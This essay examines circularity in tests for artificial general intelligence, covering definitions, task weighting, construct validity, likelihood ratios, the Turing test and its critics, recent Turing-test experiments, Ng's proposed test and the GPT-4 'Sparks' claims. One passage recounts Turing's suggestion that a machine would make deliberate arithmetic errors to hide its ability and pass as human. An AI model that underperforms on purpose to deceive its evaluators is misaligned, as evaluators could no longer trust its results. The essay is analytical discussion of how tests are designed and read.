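# Circularity in tests for artificial general intelligence

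## What makes a test of general intelligence circular

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system with broad and flexible cognitive ability, unlike a system that does one job well, such as playing chess or reading X-rays. People who use the term usually take humans as the standard of comparison, but they agree on little else. Researchers and companies have announced AGI, and critics have denied it, based on very different tests. A recurring complaint in these disputes is that the test was circular, because whoever chose it or wrote the definition behind it had settled the verdict before anyone examined the system. The philosopher Edward Feser, for example, makes this complaint about a 2026 argument in *Nature* that AGI has already arrived.

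Suppose a program answers written exam questions in forty subjects about as well as a good student but cannot move a robot arm. Hill and Marsh both want to find out whether it has general intelligence. Hill gives it forty written exams, and Marsh asks it to cook a meal in a kitchen it has never seen. The program passes Hill's test and fails Marsh's. Anyone could have predicted both results without running the program. Hill and Marsh reach opposite conclusions about its general intelligence, although they agree on every fact about the program.

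The worry predates computers, and the journalist Walter Lippmann used a similar story to mock mass intelligence testing when it was new. In *The Reliability of Intelligence Tests*, Lippmann (1922) imagined a committee of sports experts told to devise a test of athletic capacity. The test had to take no more than an hour, suit large numbers of men at once, and be valid for all men everywhere throughout their careers. Whether a golfer or a boxer came out as the better athlete would depend on what the committee included in the test.

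Four separate faults can lead to a circular verdict about general intelligence, and people often confuse them. A definition of intelligence can be circular. The choice of tasks can assume the answer. A definition can equate intelligence with a score, which leaves nothing to check the score against. Finally, a tester can use faulty reasoning to conclude from a pass that the system is general. Both believers in AGI and sceptics have committed all four.

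### Circular definitions

A definition is circular if a person must already understand the word to apply the definition, as in "general intelligence is skill at tasks that need intelligence." Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI, came near this when he described the field as the science of making machines do things that would require intelligence if people did them. His description is harmless for a field of research but no use as a criterion for judging a machine, because, as *On the Measure of a Model* (Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard, 2025) points out, it leaves open what intelligence is. Somebody still has to decide which tasks require intelligence, and people have guessed wrong. *Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence* (Roitblat, 2025) recalls that Douglas Hofstadter expected winning at chess to take general intelligence, but the programs that won did it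 by searching a tree of possible moves.

*Understanding and Benchmarking Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which argues that OpenAI's o3 model is not AGI, states that the best benchmark for intelligence is intelligence itself. That statement looks circular on its own, but the paper adds that an agent is more intelligent the more efficiently it reaches more varied goals, in more varied worlds, with less prior knowledge. A test might place the agent in ten worlds about which it knows nothing. This criterion is open to dispute, but a tester could apply it without first knowing which systems are intelligent.

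Sceptics have a circular definition of their own. The computer scientist Larry Tesler put it into words around 1970, and people have misquoted him ever since. His *CV* gives the original as "Intelligence is whatever machines haven't done yet". He was describing people who think of intelligence as uniquely human and so conclude that anything a machine manages must be something else. Under that definition, no machine can ever qualify, however it is built. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2024) describes a less obvious version. If a psychologist includes facts about the physical make-up of brains in the definition of a mental ability, a language model running on silicon logically cannot have that ability, whatever experiments show.

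### The choice of tasks

A tester can have a perfectly good definition and still beg the question, that is, assume the conclusion that the test was supposed to establish. The easiest place to do it is in the selection of tasks. Dhar and colleagues offer a formula that makes the problem easy to see. They define the generality of a model *M* as its average performance over an environment of tasks, which for a finite list of tasks comes to:

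generality of *M* = sum over all tasks *t* of *Q*(*t*) × *f*(*t*)

Here *f*(*t*) is the program's score on task *t*, between 0 and 1, and *Q*(*t*) is the weight of that task in the environment. Suppose the firm's program averages 0.9 on written questions and 0 on kitchen work. Its generality, the weighted average of its scores, is 0.81 if written questions carry nine tenths of the weight and 0.18 if they carry two tenths. With a pass mark of 0.5, the program passes under the first weighting and fails under the second, even though its scores on the tasks are the same.

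Dhar and colleagues like this measure because it requires only a diverse and representative sample, with no hidden trait called intelligence and no permanent list of important tasks. That is an advantage, but the measure does not specify what the sample should represent, and Hill and Marsh disagree about that.

The weights given to different tasks have changed over time. According to Science News' *As AI advances, the meaning of artificial general intelligence remains murky*, the idea of AGI at first included physical work such as making coffee or fixing a car. As robotics fell behind, most of the field narrowed it to tasks a person can do at a computer, and more recently to the economically valuable ones. Each step reduced the weight on tasks that machines did badly, though this could have happened without anyone cheating.

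A vague definition leaves the same freedom to whoever applies it. In 2023 researchers at Google DeepMind proposed a scale of AGI running from "emerging" to "superhuman" and placed several chatbots at its lowest level. Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?* notes that they did not specify which tasks to use, how many of them separate a general system from a narrow one, or how to measure the human skill that serves as the benchmark. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) objects that "human-level" has no well-defined reference point, since people differ in upbringing, schooling and the tools available to them. So somebody also has to choose the reference class, meaning the people or systems with which a tester compares the machine.

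A sceptic can bias a comparison between people and models through the conditions of the test as well as its content. Millière and Rathkopf describe a study in which Yair Lakretz and colleagues gave both groups sentences with nested clauses, where a verb has to agree with a subject much earlier in the sentence. The people did better, but Andrew Lampinen noticed that they had received instructions, training and feedback, while the models had received none. When he gave the models a prompt with a few worked examples, they did as well as the people or better, even on sentences with deeper nesting than any the people had seen.

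### Scores as definitions

Some testers try to avoid arguments about what a word means by choosing a procedure to define it. The idea comes from physics. Percy Bridgman, a Harvard physicist, produced pressures so high that every existing gauge broke, which left him wondering what a statement about such pressures could mean. Bridgman (1927), in *The Logic of Modern Physics*, answered that "we mean by any concept nothing more than a set of operations". On this account, length is what a person finds by laying a rod along an object repeatedly and counting. Philosophers call this view operationalism. An operational definition identifies a concept with the result of a stated procedure.

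Bridgman accepted the odd consequence that scientists with two sets of operations have two concepts and, strictly, ought to use two names. On this view, many disputes about AGI are not real disagreements. Two laboratories that reach opposite verdicts with different benchmarks have not contradicted each other, because they have measured two things and called both AGI. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) makes a related argument about cases where a single definition of AGI gives both "yes" and "no" for the same system, depending on how a tester turns it into a procedure. It argues that people in such cases are contesting the concept, and that more evidence about capabilities will not settle the matter.

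The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Operationalism* (2009) cites the philosopher Donald Gillies for the point that if a method of measurement defines a concept, and the concept has no further meaning, then the method is automatically valid and there is no point in asking whether it measures the right thing. If a test defines AGI this way, a system that passes has AGI and one that fails lacks it, whatever else either can do. Bridgman himself admitted in 1938 that he had gone too far in treating meanings and operations as synonymous.

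In 1923, before Bridgman's book appeared, the Harvard psychologist Edwin Boring wrote in *Intelligence as the Tests Test It* that "Intelligence is what the tests test". He called this definition narrow, meant it to stand only until further observation allowed psychologists to extend it, and wished they had picked a more technical word than "intelligence". Readers have often missed this caution and taken the famous line for arrogance or a joke.

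So far Boring had done nothing wrong. Anyone may define a word as they please, provided they do not later claim to have discovered what the definition guaranteed. Boring reported many findings that his definition did not guarantee and that the data could have contradicted. For example, people who do well on one test tend to do well on another, and average scores stop rising at about age fourteen.

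Boring then addressed a common complaint that the tests penalise people who work slowly but accurately. He replied that intelligence resembles power in physics, the amount of work done in a given time, so slow workers have less of it. Some competent army surgeons had scored low, which on his conception meant only that they had become competent relatively late. He cited no evidence about when they had learned their trade. He relied only on his definition of intelligence to turn a possible counterexample to the tests into a claim about the surgeons.

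When a firm defines AGI as a certain score on a test it picked, readers can expose the circularity by replacing the term with its definition. "Our system has reached AGI" becomes "our system scored 85 on the test we picked". If only the first version is exciting, the excitement comes from the ordinary meaning of "AGI", and the firm has offered no evidence that its system is AGI in that sense.

Sceptics can also make a test circular through their choice of procedure. Millière and Rathkopf discuss experiments in which Jennifer Hu and Michael Frank tested whether language models are sensitive to grammar. One method is to ask the model which of two sentences is better English. The other is to compare the probabilities the model assigns to "every child has studied" and "every child have studied". Models often do better on the second method. A critic who defines knowledge of grammar as success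 on the first will report that a model lacks it, using a definition that excludes the evidence that might change their mind.

### Construct validity

In the 1950s, psychologists worked out an alternative called construct validity. Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, defined a construct as an attribute that psychologists suppose people have and expect to show up in test performance, such as anxiety or numerical ability. Construct validity is the degree to which evidence supports reading a test score as a measure of the construct. It becomes an issue whenever nobody accepts a single criterion as fully adequate. Without it, Cronbach and Meehl thought, a tester must endlessly check each criterion against a more ultimate one.

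In their main example, scores on a test X correlate at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed a psychology exam. That correlation is enough for a psychologist who only wants to predict sweaty palms. But a psychologist who says that X measures proneness to anxiety has to consider other explanations, such as that X measures academic ambition. X also correlates at 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of tenseness, at 0.55 with how badly people think after painful electric shocks, and at 0.68 with an existing anxiety scale. It hardly correlates with social class or career aims, which counts against the ambition explanation. No single correlation proves that X measures anxiety, but a theory of anxiety predicts the overall pattern and a theory of ambition does not.

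Cronbach and Meehl called the system of laws around a construct its nomological network, and required that at least some of those laws involve observable things. They also recognized that people can publicly validate a test of the construct only if they accept roughly the same network. If one psychologist uses "aggressiveness" for open assault and another includes repressed hostility, the same evidence may convince one that a test is valid and the other that it is not. Much of the argument about AGI looks like this. Someone who thinks general intelligence includes acting in the physical world will take a high exam score from an immobile program as evidence that the exam is invalid.

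For *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had 29 experts review 445 articles that introduced language-model benchmarks. Of these articles, 78.2% defined what they set out to measure, and 47.8% of those definitions were contested. Only 53.4% of the articles gave any evidence of construct validity. Many of the benchmarks test narrow skills, such as writing database queries, so the figures do not describe tests of AGI in particular. But tests of general intelligence are probably no better, since it is the broadest construct of all. Adding more tests does not solve the problem because, as *From Mimicry to True Intelligence (TI)* (2025) points out, a series of ever harder tests can be no more valid than the tests in it.

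### From a pass to a verdict

Even with a well-made test, the following argument is invalid: if a system is generally intelligent, it will pass; this system passed; therefore it is generally intelligent. Logicians call this mistake affirming the consequent. The system may have passed for some other reason, just as a student may get a perfect exam score by seeing the answer key rather than by knowing the subject. Roitblat makes this criticism of AGI claims in general.

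One of Roitblat's cases is Winogrande, a benchmark based on an earlier set of puzzles about ambiguous pronouns. In the best-known puzzle, councilmen refuse demonstrators a permit because "they" feared violence, or because "they" advocated it, and the solver has to say who "they" are. A program might solve this without the common sense the designers thought it would take, by picking up that "feared" tends to go with councilmen and "advocated" with demonstrators. Roitblat counts ten models that scored above 85% on Winogrande using different methods, and the score does not show which method a model used. He adds that solving a large number of problems does not show general intelligence either, since a pocket calculator can solve a nearly infinite number of problems, all of one type.

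The sceptic's version has the same form: a mere pattern-matcher would fail here, this model failed, therefore it is a mere pattern-matcher. Millière and Rathkopf describe a dispute over letter puzzles, in which the solver sees how one string of letters changes and must change another in the same way. Taylor Webb and colleagues found that language models did as well as the average person or better. Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell shuffled the alphabet, saw scores fall, and concluded that the models had no general ability to reason by analogy. Webb's group answered that the shuffled version requires counting positions in the alphabet, which the models did badly unless they could run code. *From Mimicry to True Intelligence (TI)* notes that a system may also fail simply because it never met the relevant material in training. Millière and Rathkopf conclude that a model's successes and failures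 are both defeasible evidence, which further facts about the model or the test can overturn.

Roitblat goes further and holds that benchmarks have no value for inferring the cause of a success. That is too strong. A doctor who diagnoses measles from a rash also reasons from effect to cause, and crumbs on one child's shirt do tell a parent something about the cookies. Evidence of this kind never amounts to proof, but it can be weak or strong, and there is a standard way to say how strong. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the result if the hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. Bayes' theorem then gives:

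odds after the result = odds before the result × likelihood ratio

Suppose that 100 of 1,000 systems are general and the other 900 have only been trained on the format of the test. Before the test, each system has a 10% chance of being general. If general systems pass 90% of the time and format-trained ones pass 80% of the time, the likelihood ratio is 0.9 divided by 0.8, or 1.125. Ninety general systems and 720 format-trained ones pass, so a system that passes has about an 11% chance of being general, barely higher than before the test. If format-trained systems pass only 5% of the time, the likelihood ratio rises to 18. Only 45 of them pass, and a system that passes has about a 67% chance of being general.

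General systems did equally well in both cases. Even if all of them had passed the easier test, a pass would have raised the chance that a system is general only to about 12%. A pass is strong evidence of generality only if other systems rarely pass, and the score sheet doesn't include how often they do. The same arithmetic applies to failures. If clumsy instructions or a missing tool meant that general systems passed only 10% of the time, and other systems 5%, a failure would lower the chance that a system is general from 10% to about 9.5%.

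By this measure, Hill's exams provide little evidence about general intelligence. The program was going to pass them whether or not it was general, so the ratio was close to 1. The ratio was also close to 1 for its failure in Marsh's kitchen. If a test defines general intelligence, no system that lacks it can pass, so the denominator is zero and a pass appears to be conclusive proof. The arithmetic is correct, but "the system is generally intelligent" now means only that it passed the test.

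To estimate how often a system without general intelligence would pass, a tester has to find out what else can produce a pass. Cronbach and Meehl relay a useful rule about coaching. If coaching improves a pupil's schoolwork as well as the test score, the test may well measure intellectual functioning, but if it raises only the score, the test is a poor measure. Language models get a great deal of coaching, some of it by accident, because a published benchmark is likely to end up in the training data of later models.

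### The calibration problem

To estimate those two probabilities, a tester has to try the test on systems already agreed to be general and on others agreed not to be. Human beings are the only agreed positive case. Calculators and chess programs can serve as negative cases, but they are so unlike the systems in dispute that a test could separate people from calculators perfectly and still be wrong about a language model. A new test of AGI therefore has very little to be checked against. This calibration problem was solved for early thermometers, which faced a similar one, but Lippmann (1922), in *The Mystery of the "A" Men*, warned readers not to think of intelligence tests as ordinary measuring instruments. He pointed out that people had learned to isolate length and weight whether they found them in soldiers, bricks or molecules of chlorine.

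Using tests that work for people does not remove the circularity. Roitblat observes that a human intelligence test is designed to measure how much intelligence a person has, on the assumption that the person has human intelligence, whereas it is an open question whether a machine has any. Mitchell points out in Scientific American that a machine may not be able to do what a person with the same exam score could do. Millière and Rathkopf would still start from human abilities, since there is no other starting point, but would use them as a guide to what to look for rather than as a list of requirements.

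Even the claim that humans, the one positive case, have general intelligence is disputed. The psychologist Alison Gopnik told Scientific American that there is "no such thing as general intelligence, artificial or natural", only different abilities that sometimes conflict. For example, the flexibility that helps young children learn quickly also makes them poor long-term planners. If she is right, testers who use humans as the reference point would have to calibrate for each ability separately.

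## The Turing test as a criterion fixed in advance

The British mathematician Alan Turing proposed the best-known test of machine intelligence in 1950, when no computer could pass it. He therefore could not have designed it to favour or exclude a particular machine. But he did decide in advance that a successful machine would have to produce conversation that a judge would take for a person's. Critics have argued about that choice ever since, and language models can now produce such conversation, at least for a few minutes.

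### The imitation game

Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, replaced the question "Can machines think?" with a party game. If the answer depended on how people ordinarily use the words "machine" and "think", he wrote, a Gallup poll could settle it, which he thought absurd. In the game, an interrogator alone in a room exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman and has to work out which is which. The man tries to mislead the interrogator, and the woman tries to help. Turing then asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often if a machine took the man's part.

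Typed messages keep the machine's body out of the contest. Turing did not want to penalise a machine "for its inability to shine in beauty competitions", and he saw little point in dressing one up in artificial flesh. In effect, he gave Marsh's kitchen a weight of zero. But the interrogator could type questions about anything. Turing's examples include a request for a sonnet about the Forth Bridge, a chess problem and the sum of 34,957 and 70,764. His imaginary witness thinks about the sum for half a minute and gets it wrong by 100. Later in the paper, Turing explains that a machine playing the game would make deliberate arithmetic mistakes, because perfect accuracy would give it away. So even in the original version, a machine might have to hide an ability in order to pass.

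Turing answered the suggestion that somebody should try the experiment by saying that he was asking about "imaginable computers", not the ones then available. He did predict that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of making the right identification after five minutes. Later writers have often treated that figure as a pass mark, but Rahimov, Zamler and Azaria (2025) point out in *The Turing Test is More Relevant Than Ever* that Turing set no numerical threshold.

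### Definition or evidence

Turing anticipated the complaint that a machine might think very differently from a person and fail the test for that reason. He called this objection "a very strong one", but said it need not trouble us if a machine did play the imitation game well. On his view, failing the test doesn't show that a machine can't think. Interpretations of Turing differ on whether passing is enough to show that it can.

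Many people have read Turing as defining intelligence. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test*, writers sometimes use the phrase "Turing test" for any purely behavioural condition they consider logically sufficient for having a mind. Ned Block objected in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) that reading the test as an operational definition makes it infallible by definition. William Rapaport, in *Has AI Succeeded?* (2026), takes Turing to be describing how people come to judge something intelligent, which leaves open what intelligence is.

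Turing's text gives some support both to reading the test as a definition of thinking and to reading it as evidence of thinking. He called the original question "too meaningless to deserve discussion", which suggests that he meant to replace the concept outright. But he also conceded that "opinions will differ as to the appropriateness of the substitution", and he spent much of the paper answering people who believed that machines could not think, which he would not have needed to do if he were only offering a definition. The evidential reading is also more useful, because it lets people ask how strong the evidence is.

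Block rejected one proposed repair to the Turing test as circular. Judges would decide whether each witness is as intelligent as an average person, instead of which witness is the machine, so their opinions about intelligence would define it.

### Block's stored conversations

Block's main objection is that a machine could pass the Turing test without being intelligent. English has a finite number of words, so the set of all conversations that people could type in an hour is finite, though enormous. A large team of programmers picks out the conversations in which one party always replies sensibly and records them. When the judge types a sentence, the machine finds the recorded conversations that begin with it, chooses one at random and types the second line. After the judge's next remark, it looks for conversations that begin with those three lines, and it continues this way until the hour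 ends. The machine would pass any one-hour test, but Block thought it had "the intelligence of a toaster", because all the cleverness in its answers belongs to the programmers. He compared it to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once by relaying each one's moves to the other.

The obvious objection to Block's machine is that nobody could build it. Block's rough figures, which he called arbitrary, are 10<sup>15</sup> meaningful sentences and a hundred sentences in an hour, which gives 10<sup>1500</sup> possible conversations. A smaller machine could store only one reply to each thing the judge might say, but six remarks from the judge would still require 10<sup>90</sup> entries, and the observable universe contains only about 10<sup>80</sup> atoms. In *There Can Be No Turing-Test-Passing Memorizing Machines* (2014), the computer scientist Stuart Shieber used the age of the universe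 to estimate how long a test such a machine could pass, and showed that the time needed for communication shortens the estimate further. In *In support of behavioral tests of intelligence* (2015), he regards memorised answers as the best argument against behavioural tests.

Other critics object to how Block sets up the case. *On the Claim that a Table-Lookup Program Could Pass the Turing Test* (2014) argues that the table must be exhaustive, without relying on vaguely imagined tricks, and that sentient beings must not fill it by acting out a response to every possible input. The second condition excludes Block's programmers, who fill the table with the replies Aunt Bertha would give.

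Block answered the point about size by saying that his machine only had to be logically possible. That is enough to refute a definition of intelligence as passing the test, because a definition fails if even one counterexample is possible. It does little to weaken the test as evidence, because a machine too big for the universe will never exist to take it. In *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*, Shieber (2007) tried to reconcile the view that passing is not sufficient for intelligence with the view that a pass would be hard to dismiss.

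Block also worried, more practically, that a machine only has to do as well as a real person, and real people misread questions, ramble and get bored. He suggested that a modest table might be enough if the machine also had tricks like ELIZA's. ELIZA is a 1960s program that imitates a psychiatrist by spotting key words and turning the user's sentences into questions. The secretary of its author, Joseph Weizenbaum, asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it in private.

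### French's seagulls

Robert French (1990), in *Subcognition and the Limits of the Turing Test*, agreed with Turing that any machine that passed would be intelligent, but complained that the test was too hard. He imagined two philosophers on an island where the only flying animals are seagulls. Unable to define flight, they agree to certify something as flying if they cannot tell it from a seagull on a radar screen. The test correctly rejects bullets and soap bubbles, but it also rejects helicopters, jets and hummingbirds.

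French thought an interrogator could always expose a computer by asking questions he called subcognitive, which draw on unconscious associations that people acquire by living. The day before the test, she asks a sample of people to rate "Flugly", from 0 to 10, as a child's name for a teddy bear and as the surname of a glamorous film star. French expected people to find the name quite plausible for the bear and hopeless for the star. The next day she asks the human and the computer the same questions, and identifies as human the one whose ratings are closer to the sample's average. She could also ask for ratings of dry leaves as hiding places, or grand pianos as wheelbarrows.

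French argued that banning such questions would not help, because questions about analogies and categories, which are just what a test of intelligence should include, rely on the same associations. He added that a person with eyes on their knees would also fail, having experienced bicycles and crowded hallways differently, though nobody thinks eye position matters to intelligence. He returned to the argument in *Peeking behind the screen* (2000), calling the standard test already too hard to be a reasonable test of machine intelligence.

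A defender of Turing can reply that the test was meant only as a sufficient condition, so it doesn't matter if some intelligent machines fail. The islanders in French's seagull analogy say the same about helicopters, which fly but fail the seagull test. But if only seagulls ever pass, the islanders will learn very little about flight.

Peter Turney challenged the claim that a computer would need human experience to pass the test, reporting in 2001 that a simple program, PMI-IR, could find human-like answers to subcognitive questions by counting how often words appeared together on 350 million web pages. French and a colleague replied in *Why co-occurrence information alone is not sufficient to answer subcognitive questions* (2001) that the program failed even on simple questions of this kind, and that a clever interrogator would unmask the computer anyway. Language models learn far more from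 text than PMI-IR did. In *Turing-like tests for language and vision demonstrate a narrowing gap* (2026), Zhang, Pavarino and colleagues compared 636 people with 37 AI agents on six tasks, including word association, and the title describes the general trend. French's claim about what a machine would need to pass therefore looks weaker than it did in 1990, but his claim about what the test measures has held up better, because the test still measures human associations even if a machine can learn them from text.

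### The 73% result

The best-known modern version is in Jones and Bergen's *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (2026), whose results were first released in 2025. They recruited 284 people, 126 of them undergraduates in San Diego and the other 158 through an online recruitment site. In each game, an interrogator held two typed conversations side by side for up to five minutes, one with another participant and one with a program, then said which was the human. Participants played eight rounds and took turns as interrogator and human witness. The median game lasted 4.2 minutes and had eight messages, about four from each side.

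OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and Meta's Llama 3.1 were prompted to behave like a young, introverted person who knows internet culture and uses slang. Interrogators picked GPT-4.5 as the human, over a real person, in 73% of its games. They picked Llama in 56%, which was not significantly different from chance. Without the persona, GPT-4.5 was picked in 36%. The two baselines, also without the persona, were ELIZA, a keyword program from the 1960s, at 23%, and the older GPT-4o at 21%. ELIZA is the kind of agreed negative case that a test of AGI usually lacks. It clearly failed, so the interrogators were not guessing blindly, although they still chose it over a person in nearly a quarter of its games.

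Interrogators chose GPT-4.5, given a persona prompt, as the human in 73% of games. If they had been unable to tell it from a person, they would have chosen it half the time. Reversing their verdicts would have correctly identified the machine in 73% of games, so they were responding to a real difference between the witnesses but misreading it. They seem to have had an idea of how a person types to a stranger, and the model matched that idea better than the actual people did.

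Rahimov and colleagues argue that a machine should never score above 50% in a Turing test, and that a higher score shows the experiment was run incorrectly. "Incorrectly" is a bit strong, since careful judges can share a mistaken stereotype. They were discussing an earlier study by Jones and Bergen, in which people took GPT-4 for a human 54% of the time, but their argument applies with more force to 73%. They also complain that the interrogators in the three-party study had no bonus for correct answers and got worse at spotting machines as the rounds went on. Turing did not mention 50%. He compared the machine's success with how often a man passes for a woman, which might be more than half the time. But above 50%, a higher score reflects a larger error by the judges, so it is odd that a 2026 article in *Nature* cites the 73% as evidence that AGI has arrived. Jones and Bergen themselves write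 that their results raise questions about how well the test measures intelligence.

### Longer and stricter versions

*Cultural Competence in Context* (Segersven and Henttonen, 2026) reports an experiment in Finland in which 36 people played in Finnish against ChatGPT 5.2, in games that lasted 30 to 100 minutes. The researchers expected the model to fail, because it had probably seen much less Finnish than English in training and because everyday Finnish differs markedly from the formal language. They let the model write its own persona prompt, which gave its aim (in English translation) as "not to appear intelligent or helpful" but to be credible as an ordinary person. The judges' final verdicts were 17 right, 16 wrong and 3 undecided.

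When judges tried to tell ChatGPT from humans, they cited colloquial language as a sign that a witness was human in 23 exchanges. They were right twice, wrong 15 times and undecided 6 times, which is worse than chance. Language had been the most reliable clue in older studies, where people tried to pass as members of social groups they did not belong to.

The Finnish experiment is weaker evidence of a pass than it sounds. Segersven and Henttonen counted the model as passing if the judges' accuracy did not differ significantly from chance, which is easier to achieve with fewer judges. Their score of 17 right out of 33 is compatible with a long-run accuracy of nearly two thirds. The games were long, but judges asked only about five questions each, hardly more than in San Diego.

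Judges have identified the machine in other experiments with stricter rules. Sharon Temtsin and colleagues set no time limit in *A Rigorous Turing Test* (2025), and GPT-4 Turbo failed. Rahimov and colleagues report that judges identified it in 97% of cases, and they attribute this result to the longer conversations. They also report that in a smaller study by Ricardo Restrepo Echavarría, judges identified ChatGPT-4 in nine out of ten conversations, after about seven minutes each. Their explanation of Temtsin's result may be right, but neither study used GPT-4.5, so the difference from the San Diego result could also come from the model or its prompt.

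Rahimov and colleagues tested a small model, Llama 3.2 1B, under two sets of rules. They first gave it a persona prompt and had it talk to one person at a time for two minutes. Only 18 of 41 people (44%) recognised it as AI. Other participants then had five minutes to compare it with a human side by side, with a bonus for a correct answer, and 22 of 31 (71%) identified it. By a 50% standard, the model passed the first test and failed the second. The comparison is rough because several rules changed at once, and because everyone in the first test was talking to a machine, so a participant who always answered "AI" would always have been right.

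Rapaport concludes that there is no single Turing test, only a family of similar tests. He contrasts credulous judges who have a friendly chat with experts who probe aggressively for missing abilities. The students and online recruits in San Diego were probably closer to the friendly judges, while French's interrogator, who has survey results to work from, is at about the opposite extreme.

### Ng's test of unseen work

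Andrew Ng, a computer scientist and prominent AI teacher, wants to keep the judge's freedom to choose what to test but no longer require the program to pass as human. *How to Test for Artificial General Intelligence* (Ng, 2026) proposes a "Turing-AGI Test" in which the candidate, either a program or a skilled professional, gets a computer with internet access, a browser and Zoom. The judge designs several days of work and does not reveal it beforehand. For example, the candidate might train as a call-centre operator and then take calls, with feedback along the way. A program passes if it does the job as well as a skilled human.

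Ng objects to the imitation because programs in the Loebner Prize, a Turing-test competition that ran from 1991 to 2019, had to fake human typing errors to fool the judges. He also objects to benchmarks with a fixed set of questions, since developers tune their models to them, at least indirectly. A program could pass his test even if it did the work in a thoroughly unhuman way, which answers French's complaint about helicopters. The test also avoids the circularity that Block found in asking judges to rate intelligence, because Ng's judge rates the work.

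But the test also looks for one particular kind of ability, competent remote office work, and Marsh's kitchen still doesn't count. Ng defines AGI as AI that can do any intellectual task a human can, but he does not say how many jobs a program must do, who chooses the judges or how they should score the results. A program that learned to run a call centre would have shown that it could learn that job, but not that it could do any intellectual task a human can.

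Keeping the tasks secret stops developers from tailoring a system to the test, but a judge who knows where current models are weak can still choose tasks to exploit those weaknesses. Ng writes that it would be a good thing if every AI system fell short, because that would deflate the hype about AGI. It would be better if someone who doesn't hope for that result picked the judges.

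## The 2023 claim of "sparks" of general intelligence in GPT-4

In March 2023, the month OpenAI released its language model GPT-4, a Microsoft Research team led by Sébastien Bubeck published *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence*. The paper described experiments with an early version of the model and concluded that GPT-4 was an early, incomplete form of AGI. Turing had described his test decades before any machine could pass it, whereas Bubeck's team already had GPT-4 when they searched its answers for a pattern that would reveal general intelligence.

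### The 1994 definition

*Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence* at first took its definition of intelligence from a statement that the psychologist Linda Gottfredson published in the *Wall Street Journal* in December 1994, with 52 signatories, and later reprinted in *Mainstream Science on Intelligence* (Gottfredson, 1997). The statement treats intelligence as a very general capability that includes the ability to reason, plan, solve problems, think abstractly, grasp complicated ideas, learn quickly and learn from experience. Gottfredson had invited 131 researchers to sign, and 48 explicitly refused. Donald Campbell, a former president of the American Psychological Association, said that he and Lee Cronbach, co-author of the 1955 paper on construct validity, were among those who refused.

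In Microsoft Research's *AI Frontiers* (2023), a podcast from the same month, Bubeck said that GPT-4 could not plan ahead, began every session with no memory of the last, and was hard to teach anything new. It therefore had gaps in planning and both kinds of learning, three of the seven abilities. He called it "lowercase" AGI and thought that memory and learning would make it the uppercase kind. Columbia Engineering notes that the team also admitted that GPT-4 could not do all human work and had no inner desires.

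Nobody had said how many of the seven abilities a system needs to count as an early version of AGI. The scientist and entrepreneur Gary Marcus, in *The Sparks of AGI?* (2023), asked whether ELIZA, Siri or a calculator, which does solve problems, might also qualify.

Bender and Hanna (2025), in *'Foolhardy at best, and deceptive and dangerous at worst'*, write that they told Bubeck about the statement's context, and that he and his co-authors quickly removed both the definition and the citation. Gottfredson had written the statement in defence of *The Bell Curve*, a book that attributes differences in intelligence between racial groups mostly to genes. This is the critics' own account, though it gives Bubeck credit for acting. They also write that his team "had no other source to cite", which is wrong, because Legg and Hutter (2007), in *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence*, had gathered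 about seventy definitions, including the 1994 one.

The team kept its conclusion after deleting the definition. That suggests the definition had never done much to support the conclusion.

A less tainted definition would not have made the question neutral, if Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart (2024) are right in *Unsocial Intelligence*. They call intelligence a thick concept, one that both describes and evaluates, as "health" does. To define it, somebody has to decide which abilities are worth having, and no experiment can show that translation, for example, matters more than arithmetic. They cite Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig, who wrote in 2023 that language models had already achieved "the most important parts of AGI" while conceding that the models were weak at arithmetic and at sticking to facts.

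A test can become circular when the person deciding which abilities matter already knows which ones the machine has. Value judgments alone don't make a test circular. Doctors can discover that a patient is unhealthy, even though "healthy" is partly a term of approval.

### A unicorn, nine eggs and a sum

Bubeck's team first tested GPT-4 with mathematical puzzles and questions about poetry, but each time they suspected that the answer was somewhere online. Bubeck then asked it to draw a unicorn in TikZ, a language for making diagrams by typing out shapes and coordinates. The drawing was abstract and imperfect, but it had the horn, the tail and the other parts in place. He was sure that nobody had put a TikZ unicorn online, because it would be an odd thing to do, and he says that further experiments confirmed this. He concluded that GPT-4 "really understood something".

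A program that could only copy would have failed to draw a unicorn in TikZ unless its training data contained such a drawing. A generally intelligent program would probably have succeeded, but so might one that recombined what it had read, since people have written a great deal about what unicorns look like and a great deal of TikZ code for circles and triangles. The drawing is therefore good evidence that GPT-4 wasn't just copying, but poor evidence that it was generally intelligent rather than recombining text. Some people would reply that applying a familiar idea in an unfamiliar medium is what understanding is. They may be right, but that is a claim about the definition of understanding, which the drawing can't settle.

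Another puzzle, described by WinBuzzer (2023), asked GPT-4 to stack a book, nine eggs, a laptop, a bottle and a nail in a stable way. The researchers found its solution ingenious. The eggs are the hard part because they roll and crack, so a solver has to spread them out on something flat and rest something flat on top. We would expect a sensible answer from a generally intelligent system that reasoned from the objects' shapes and weights, but also a fairly sensible one from a system that recombined text. Plenty of writing mentions that eggs roll and laptops are flat, even if nobody had ever stacked these particular objects.

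More puzzles might have distinguished between the two explanations. The team could have drawn up a hundred random lists of objects, some very strange, and counted how many of GPT-4's proposed stacks would stand up. If GPT-4 was relying on familiar descriptions, it should have done worse as the objects became less familiar.

Bubeck's favourite example of a failure is an arithmetic problem. GPT-4 is given the expression 3 × 7 + 21 × 27 and has to change one digit so that the total changes in a specified way. The total is 588, so to reach 591, for example, a solver can change the 7 to an 8. The natural method is to try changing each digit and check the total. GPT-4 instead named a digit more or less at random, got the total wrong and then made further mistakes in justifying the first. Bubeck blamed the way it writes, one word after another with no plan.

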